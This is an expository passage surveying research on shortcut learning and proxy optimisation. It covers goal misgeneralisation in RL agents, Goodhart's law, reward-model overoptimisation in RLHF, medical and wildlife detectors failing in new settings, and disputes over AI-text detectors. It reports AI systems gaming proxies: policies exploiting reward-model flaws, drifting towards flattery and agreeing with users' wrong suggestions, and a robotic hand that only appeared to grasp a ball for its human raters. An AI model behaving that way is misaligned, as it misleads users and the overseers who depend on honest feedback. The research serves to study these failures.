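If the training data contain no exceptions, they can't show which cue is the intended one, so any remedy has to rely on an assumption. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, assume that the shortcut is the cue more strongly correlated with the label. Their method compresses each image into a list of numbers and, during training, adds the most noise to those that correlate best with the label, which makes the classifier less sensitive to them. It doesn't need exceptions or labels for the shortcut. But if the intended cue correlated best, the method would add noise mainly to that cue. Pal and colleagues reply that their method reduces the classifier's response to a cue without eliminating it, and they report no loss of performance on data without shortcuts.

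### Classifiers that model the whole picture

An ordinary classifier learns P(label | image). Once it can label most images correctly from the background, further training on those images does little to make it learn about birds. A generative classifier instead learns P(image | label), meaning what pictures of waterbirds and of landbirds look like, and then applies Bayes' rule. To learn P(image | label) well, it has to model both the bird and the background.

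Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and are used in many image generators. To classify a photograph, they added noise and had the model remove it, once given the label "waterbird" and once given "landbird". They then chose the label that gave the smaller error. For text, they used a language model in a similar way.

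On the birds, the generative classifier scored 79.4% in the worst group, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary classifier. Li and colleagues trained every network from scratch, so these figures aren't comparable with those for pretrained networks. The generative classifier also did better in the worst case on the other four benchmarks they tried, which included satellite images and tissue slides from a new hospital.

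The generative classifiers' advantage seems to come from predicting the input from the label. Larger ordinary classifiers did no better on the birds, and teaching an ordinary text classifier to model the text as an extra task didn't help either. On a collection of toxic and harmless comments, the extra task left worst-group accuracy at about 35%, while the generative version of the same network reached 61.4%. During training, the ordinary classifier's learning signal from typical examples soon faded almost to nothing, but the generative classifier's did not.

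Generative classifiers also have drawbacks. The diffusion version has to process each image many times for every possible label, which Li and colleagues say takes too much computation to be practical at present. On the toxic comments, the generative classifier's overall accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for the ordinary classifier. They also tested a small artificial problem in which the shortcut was right 90% of the time and the intended cue could separate the classes perfectly. A simple generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression, which tends towards the widest margin, needed thousands. But when they made the intended cue four times as noisy, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary examples and exceptions. Generative classifiers seem to favour whichever cue goes with the label most consistently.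 In the original coloured digits that cue is colour, so they would probably fail there too.

### Running past the coin

Planted cues can mislead agents as well as classifiers. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past pits and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates an endless supply of new levels but always puts the coin at the right-hand end.

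Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on this game by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to reward. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin. It learned to play well, even on levels it had never seen. The researchers then placed the coin at random within each level. The agent still jumped the pits and dodged the enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

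The researchers counted two kinds of failure separately. In one, the agent died or got stuck, which is a failure of skill. In the other, the agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level, which takes as much skill as success did in training. They call this goal misgeneralisation. Getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end had required the same actions in every training level, and the agent had learned to do the second, or something close to it. A more careful definition of the reward would have changed nothing, because the reward was already for getting the coin in every level. When the researchers moved the coin in some training levels, the agent missed it less often in the test.

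A cow detector that relies on grass gives a wrong answer on the beach, and its user decides what to do next. An agent with the wrong goal takes a series of competent steps towards it, so better skills can make the result worse. This competence may also reassure people who are watching. Someone who measured only how far the CoinRun agent got would not notice the problem. Counting coins would reveal it, but only after the agent had run past them, which is too late if a single mistake is serious.

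Later experiments found the same failure in other settings. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and was trained alongside an expert that did so. The agent learned to follow its partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, despite repeated penalties. They also gave a language model example dialogues in which the model asked for the values of unknown quantities before working out a sum. When given a sum with no unknowns, the model still asked a needless question before answering.

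Underspecification can affect goals as well as answers, so which goal an agent learns can depend on chance. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It mostly chose the gem, so it seemed to have a general preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They found that the agents detected the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that changing only the random seed could change which object an agent preferred.

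An agent can also keep track of the intended goal while mostly pursuing another, much as the bird classifiers had learned about birds. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network trained to find cheese that was always near the top right-hand corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location, and could partly steer the agent to other places by altering them.

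*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimise its largest regret instead of maximising its average reward. Regret is the gap in a level between the best achievable reward and what the agent gets. If the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000, an agent that ignores it loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. When the objective is the largest regret, that one level counts heavily. The paper proves that an agent that comes close to this objective can't have the wrong goal, as the paper defines it, whereas one that comes close to the best average reward can. In the experiments, training methods that seek out high-regret levels were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the ideal agent. Like training on the worst group of birds, the method works only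 if exceptions are available, so the program that generates the levels has to be able to put the coin somewhere else.

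## When something is optimised against the detector's score

In the experiments with planted cues, researchers changed the environment on purpose. Using the detector can also change the environment, if people start to choose or produce cases because they score highly. If a picture library paid for every photograph that the grass detector labelled "cow", photographers would soon send it pictures of lawns. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people try to use them for control, an idea now called Goodhart's law.

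### Why top scores disappoint

A score can become less informative among the top scorers even if nobody games it. Suppose a detector scores answers to questions, and each score is the answer's quality plus an independent error, or noise. Quality and noise both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Across all answers, the score has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. The average quality of answers with a given score is

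score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

Here the fraction is one half, so answers that score 4 have an average quality of 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, noise. Among the top 1% of answers by score, the correlation between score and quality is only 0.30.

It still makes sense to pick the highest score, because the top scorer among 100 answers has an average quality of 1.8, and the top scorer among 10,000 has 2.7. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls such cases "benign" because quality keeps rising while its correlation with the score falls towards zero.

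Rare but very large errors are worse. Suppose one answer in 1,000, whatever its quality, triggers a fault that adds at least 10 points to its score. Half of these faults add more than 20 points, a quarter add more than 40, and so on. The other answers have the same noise as before.

| Answers to choose from | Average quality of the top scorer, bell-curve noise | The same, with rare faults |
|---|---|---|
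| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0 |

Among 10,000 answers, the highest-scoring one almost certainly has the largest fault, and its quality is no better than average. A developer who tested the detector on 300 random answers would probably see no faults.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than exponentially. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the noise is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the score threshold eventually brings the average quality of the selected cases back to the average for all cases. If the noise has a light tail, like a bell curve, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected cases rises without limit.

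In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) derive a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when the noise is heavy-tailed and the goal is bounded. If the score correlates with the goal at ρ, they suggest selecting at least a share of √(1/ρ² − 1) of the cases. At a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least about half. Safely selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also show that selection can do unlimited harm if the errors have the heaviest tails for the worst cases, even when they average zero at every level of quality.

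### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, one of which is noise. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates each with height and basketball.

- Regressional: selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random person who is seven feet tall is probably not as good as a star player of six foot three.
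- Extremal: the relationship between proxy and goal is different at extreme values. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone raises the proxy in a way that has no effect on the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players tend to be tall, and starts practising basketball.
- Adversarial: someone with a different goal exploits the proxy. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

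The remedies differ too. The causal problem disappears if you only choose among existing cases rather than changing them. For the extremal problem, the post recommends choosing an option whose score is high but still resembles cases in the data the proxy was based on. If the only problem is regressional, the post advises choosing the highest score. This is right for bell-curve noise, but not for the rare faults in the table. Those faults are also independent noise, but with them the top scorer among 10,000 answers is no better than a random one.

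### Reward models as detectors of good answers

Developers of language models optimise against a detector deliberately. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer they will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer the first answer to the second is

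1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Developers then train a language model, the policy, to produce answers that score highly. A simpler method is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising against a reward model's score affects the quality of the answers. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

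The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score stayed high. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the original policy. The gold score followed the curves

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α determines the initial gain, and β determines how fast it erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more would make the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

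Larger proxies had higher peak gold scores and a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as the smaller policy's did.

Normally distributed noise in the proxy score can't explain why the gold score fell, because under such noise the gold score keeps rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy could learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and the policy would then write answers far longer than any in that data.

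Heavy-tailed errors are another possible explanation, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A sample of that size could easily miss faults that affect one text in 100,000. The researchers also used an automated search to look for high-scoring text, but found only small gains in reward.

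### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design with newer models, including a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold score. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%. √(log M) fitted the results much better than M or √M, but only slightly better than log M.

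They also derive an upper limit on the gain, for a model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so on average at most 2pM of them suit the question, and the comparisons reveal nothing about the rest. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimisation can't raise this limit, but it can still exploit the proxy's errors. A developer with few comparisons should therefore stop sooner.

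### Length, format and agreement with the user

Researchers have identified several proxies that reward models use. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. They compared people's preferences with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges. The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's.

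List formatting was a fairly good cue because people liked lists too, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the choices differed on more than half. The training data may partly explain this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the people who labelled the data chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, so a reward model could slightly lower its training loss by favouring jargon. Further training on pairs that penalised these features reduced the overall rate of disagreement only to 32.5%.

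Developers already knew that reward models tend to favour long answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a standard leaderboard at the time. On school mathematics problems, an older model favoured long answers, but several newer ones penalised them and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also gave lower scores to answers that began with an expression of doubt, even correct ones.

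Agreement with the user was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that reward models could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models scored the wrong answer higher in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. For length and expressions of doubt, the researchers could reduce the bias by finding the direction in the model's internal activity that went with the feature and subtracting it. This lowered accuracy on a general test by less than one percentage point. Doing the same for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or caused other problems.

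Removing one proxy can also increase reliance on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalising length may push the policy towards features that correlate with length, most likely flattery and a confident tone. Written principles don't necessarily prevent reliance on proxies either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers fitted a reward model to preferences that a language model had formed by following principles that discouraged flattery, but the reward model still gave flattery a positive weight. When the researchers required undesirable behaviours to have zero or negative weight, the reward model became less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

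Optimising for such features can make a model much less accurate. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained to answer legal questions. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy had fallen by 43 percentage points. An overall measure of success can also hide the damage. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots trained on scores from a visual reward model completed more tasks, but one kind of failure became more common.

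### Stopping early and collecting fresh labels

Optimising against a proxy can still be useful. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, moderate optimisation improved the gold score, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this initial improvement as typical. But developers can't assume how long the improvement will last. In the legal experiment, which ran for 476 steps, accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 while the reward rose.

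Developers can also retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers, so that it learns from the cases it has been getting wrong. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. The best approach was to train each new reward model on all the labels so far and restart the policy from its original state. In the first round, over-optimisation pushed the gold score below zero, but by the fourth round the score stayed positive. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Policies that were carried over from the previous round instead of restarted often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation.

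Gao and colleagues had predicted these diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, their curve for reinforcement learning implies that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds and training a new reward model for each adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but from three to four adds only 0.29βd. Retraining doesn't change α, so it wouldn't remove the loss from ordinary noise.

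Averaging several reward models is a less dependable remedy. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one, at least when the models were small. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes that reward models with the same pre-training tend to make the same errors, which averaging can't remove. The paper's remedy is to replace some of the proxy's scores with gold-standard checks at random during training. Frequent checks reduced the part of the policy's reward that wasn't matched by a gain in quality.

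In the simulated experiments, the gold model's labels are correct by definition, but people's labels can be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball but learned only to look as if it were doing so. More labels from the same viewers would have kept rewarding the trick, because the viewers couldn't tell the difference.

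## Detectors measured in the field

Researchers chose what to change in the experiments with planted cues and reward models. In hospitals, forests and universities, conditions change without anyone choosing them, and usually several change at once. This makes field measurements harder to interpret, but they show how much accuracy detectors lose in real use.

### Accuracy in two settings

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each one on held-out examples from its training setting and on examples from a new setting. Some new settings were new versions of well-known image tests, which other researchers had built by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Others came from practical applications, such as satellite photographs from later years and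 animal photographs from automatic cameras at new sites.

In most of these comparisons, plotting models' accuracy in the new setting against their accuracy in the old one gave points close to a straight line, even though the bounds from statistical theory allow almost any accuracy in the new setting. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

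| Old setting | New setting | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | Rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite photographs | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs | New camera sites, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs | New camera sites, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

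Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data typically moved it along the line relating scores on old examples to scores in the new setting. Where that relationship holds, the detector that scores best on old examples is usually also the best one for the new setting.

Most models still lost accuracy. Miller and colleagues explain both the line and the loss with a simple model, in which inputs from two classes form two round clouds of points. In the new setting, the distance between the centres is multiplied by α and the spread of each cloud by γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. Let z be accuracy on a stretched scale, where 50% is 0, 84% is 1 and 98% is 2. For a linear detector,

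z in the new setting ≈ (α/γ) · z in the old setting.

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a detector with 84% accuracy falls to 76%, and one with 98% accuracy falls to 92%. The second is still more accurate, but it makes more than three times as many errors as before.

The random movement has almost no effect on the result because, in thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one the detector uses. Miller and colleagues note that an adversary who knew the detectors could choose a direction that broke the line. A shortcut that stops working can also break it without an adversary, because the change affects the cue that some detectors rely on.

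Part of the accuracy lost on the rebuilt tests seems to come from fitting quirks of the old data. Networks trained on ImageNet and never on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. But they still lost some, although people do about equally well on both versions, so the rebuilt test must also be harder for current methods in some way that doesn't affect people.

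### When a better score stops helping

Miller and colleagues found no such line for tissue slides from a new hospital. The models were trained to detect tumour in small patches of tissue, using slides from three hospitals, and tested on slides from a fourth. Li and colleagues, who used the same collection, mention a laboratory's staining method as a possible misleading cue. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the old hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. The spread remained wide when the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Strong random alterations to the training images narrowed it but didn't remove it.

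Detectors that do better in their original setting can do worse in a new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks on coloured digits after switching some labels at random. With few wrong labels, the networks that did better in the old setting also did better in the new one, where colour was a less reliable cue. With many wrong labels, the relationship reversed. The researchers found the same reversal with satellite images in which the region was a misleading cue, but only among networks that had fitted every wrong label.

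Their explanation is that a network has to use irrelevant details to fit a wrong label, since the relevant features point to the right answer. The more wrong labels it memorises, the more of these details it responds to, and a new setting can change many of them at once. Collecting more data of the same quality doesn't help. If 1% of labels are wrong, 1,000 examples include 10 errors and 100,000 include 1,000. In the paper's simulations with a linear detector, larger training sets raised accuracy in the old setting and lowered it in the new one. With the satellite images, the usual relationship returned in a weaker form among networks that hadn't fitted all the wrong labels, for example because training had stopped early.

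A straight-line relationship between old and new scores may also mean only that the test did too little to penalise shortcuts. In Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits, a colour detector beats a perfect shape detector in training, by 85% to 75%. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the new setting, the colour detector still wins, so the detector with the better old score also has the better new one. In their actual test, the shape detector wins. A benchmark that included only changes that left colour a good cue would reward reliance on it. Salaudeen and colleagues find this fault in many popular benchmarks. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* shows how much results depend on the choice of environments. Adding an environment in which colour was still a fairly good cue left a wide gap between a method's typical accuracy and its worst. Adding one in which the link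 between colour and label was reversed mostly closed the gap, because methods could now learn from the reversal.

A line is therefore evidence that the cues the models relied on still worked after one particular change, but it is little evidence about a change that removes those cues. Methods that forecast a detector's accuracy from unlabelled new inputs have a similar weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods fail on datasets where a misleading cue is strongly correlated with the label. They did much better on subgroups without such a cue, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

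### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network's AUROC was 0.93 on held-out images from those two sources but 0.82 on images from Indiana.

About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for pneumonia, gives an AUROC of 0.86 on the pooled data. The researchers also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Maps of the regions that influenced the network highlighted, among other things, the small metal markers that technicians place in the corner to show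 left and right.

The researchers then varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two sources by selecting which images to include. As the difference grew, AUROC rose on held-out images from those sources but not on images from Indiana. This is close to a planted-cue experiment with real hospitals. It is better evidence that the pneumonia network relied on the source than the fact that a network can recognise the source.

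Early detectors of COVID-19 had a more extreme version of the same problem, because developers often took positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data. AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out images but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. To find the proxies, they mapped which pixels influenced the networks, and trained another network to redraw negative X-rays to look positive and positive ones to look negative. Both methods pointed to features outside the lungs, such as text markers near the edge of the image.

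### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Hundreds of hospitals have adopted a sepsis alarm from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the alarm against records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

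Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the alarm went off in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alarms were correct. Unlike the breast-cancer detector on an unfamiliar scanner, this alarm couldn't have been fixed by a new threshold, because it ranked patients poorly.

A later study at the same university suggests that the alarm was responding partly to signs that doctors already suspected an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the alarm using its scores up to different points in a patient's stay. AUROC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay and 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. With only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test when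 doctors suspect a serious infection, it was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

The likely explanation is that the alarm partly detects doctors' suspicions, through the tests and drugs they order. Those orders are a good sign of sepsis, so a developer who tests the alarm on complete records will find that it works. But an alarm is useful only if it goes off before doctors suspect sepsis, when they have not yet placed those orders.

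### Cameras in new places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained and tested a species classifier on photographs from 20 automatic wildlife cameras. Each camera stays in one place, so its photographs all have the same background. The classifier got the species wrong in about 19% of new photographs from the sites it had trained on, and in about 41% of those from other sites.

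Cropping each photograph to the animal removed most of the background and reduced the classifier's error rates to about 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. The rate was still more than twice as high at new sites, so the background can't have been the only problem. Lighting, camera angle and distance also differ between sites. Networks trained only to find the animals handled new sites better than networks trained to name the species. Similarly, the networks trained on mismatched birds could outline a bird while getting its type wrong.

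These losses are compatible with the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found between models' performance at familiar camera sites and at new ones, since models can keep their ranking while all of them get worse.

### The dispute over AI-text detectors

In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to check every submission to one of its tracks. The conference rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review, according to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026). Whether such decisions are fair depends largely on how often the detector flags human-written text, and published estimates range from almost never to almost always.

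*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American pupils aged about 13. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the pupils' essays as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

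Liang and colleagues suspected that the proxy was low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict the words of a text. Language models tend to write such text, but so do people with a small vocabulary. To test this, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The edited essays contained some AI writing, so a working detector should have flagged more of them. Instead, the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%, while perplexity rose. Asking ChatGPT to simplify the word choices in the pupils' essays raised the share from 5% to 57%. This is weaker evidence, because a working detector would also have flagged more essays after ChatGPT edited them.

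In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) reached a very different conclusion about newer tools. They collected 1,992 passages people had written before 2020, including news, novels, blogs, reviews and résumés, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. The detector Pangram had an AUROC of at least 0.9979 for every combination of genre and model. Its rates of false alarms and misses were close to zero on medium and long passages, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they generally stayed below 1% on short ones. Pangram was also the only tool that could keep false alarms to 0.5% without missing much more AI text.

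Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tools tested. Most of the detectors Liang and colleagues tested were built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Jabarian and Imas included an open-source detector trained on GPT-2's output. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, so it did worse than guessing on some genres. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of their work from BFI at the University of Chicago, reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text.

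Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, show how far tools can differ on the same texts. They ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company, where one of the researchers works. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the rate of false alarms ranged from 0.0% to 100%. (A detector that flags everything may simply have an unsuitable threshold, since the researchers used each tool as it came.)

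Their data also allow a cleaner test of style than comparing TOEFL candidates with American pupils, who also differ in age and topic. Each manuscript has two versions with the same author and content, one from before a professional editor corrected the English and one from after. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing lowered one detector's false alarm rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The drop fits the idea that detectors penalise limited English, but the rise is evidence against it. The detectors evidently use different proxies, so it is too simple to say that AI detectors in general are biased against non-native writers.

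Several other teams have tested commercial tools on text that is almost certainly human because it predates ChatGPT. Epoch AI, a research group, used passages by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Nakajima and Mizuno used published abstracts, as did Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*.

| Human-written texts | Detector | Flagged as AI |
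|---|---|---|
| 91 TOEFL essays (Liang and colleagues) | Seven tools from 2023, on average | 61% |
| 88 essays by American pupils (Liang and colleagues) | The same seven tools | 5% |
| Manuscripts by non-native speakers, 2018–22 (Park and colleagues) | RoBERTa (open source) | 93% |
| The same manuscripts | Binoculars (open source) | 0.0% |
| 495 passages by well-known writers (Epoch AI) | Originality.ai | 4% |
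| The same passages | Pangram and GPTZero | 0% |
| 306 abstracts, 2013–15 (Karr and colleagues) | Pangram and GPTZero | 0% |
| 5,000 abstracts, 2009–18 (Nakajima and Mizuno) | Pangram | 0.02% |

Small tests can't establish very low false positive rates. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts, but a tool that wrongly flags 1.5% of such texts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 200. The 5,000 abstracts are much stronger evidence, because Pangram flagged only one of them.

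The texts differ too. Published abstracts have been edited, and well-known authors write unusually well, so neither collection shows how the best tools would treat unedited essays by learners of English. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the detection company Turnitin has replied to Liang and colleagues that its own tool treats native and non-native writers differently only in texts under 300 words.

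The third difference is what counts as an error. Karr and colleagues asked a language model to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. The researchers describe this as a risk of false positives, because an author who has AI polish the wording still owns the ideas. But a language model did rewrite these texts, so the flags are correct for someone who wants to know whether AI produced the wording. Pangram separated originals from rewrites well, with an AUROC of 0.98 for the older abstracts. The designers of the detector and the university that buys it may have different targets, as with the lie detector that tracks nervousness.

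Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 15% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023–25. The rate was 27% in theology but only 2% in chemistry. They link high scores to long words and academic vocabulary, which suggests that the detector penalises the style of the humanities. But a fixed bias against that style can't explain the recent flags unless scholars in theology and political science have changed how they write, because Pangram flagged none of the 152 abstracts in those fields from 2013–15. Undisclosed use of AI is a plausible alternative, but the published labels can't show which explanation is right because nobody recorded who had used AI.

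Results depend even more on definitions when detectors can return verdicts between "human" and "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false alarm rates on university applications from before ChatGPT when only clear "AI" verdicts counted. When the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence, GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold. Applicants submit several essays each, so the chance that a detector wrongly flags at least one is higher than the rate for a single essay.

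A tool that raises few false alarms can still miss a lot of AI text. Epoch AI had language models imitate particular authors after reading five passages by each. Pangram caught all the text the models wrote from a simple prompt, but it missed 10% of the imitations overall and 25% of those of scientific writing. Studies of tools that disguise AI text have had conflicting results. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught text from one such tool, StealthGPT, while Karr and colleagues found that another, Undetectable AI, got more than 96% of AI-written abstracts past both Pangram and GPTZero.

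### Easy questions with small changes

The best general-purpose language models now score so highly on many tests that it is hard to tell from an average where they still fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four. Within each family, the task stayed the same but details such as names, order or layout changed.

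They asked each question six times and used the results to estimate two rates: how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
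| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some drop is inevitable, because a model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 85% of the time. The distribution of errors matters more. Each of the top 12 models failed only one of the four questions in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed any, whereas a model that lacked a skill should fail all four.

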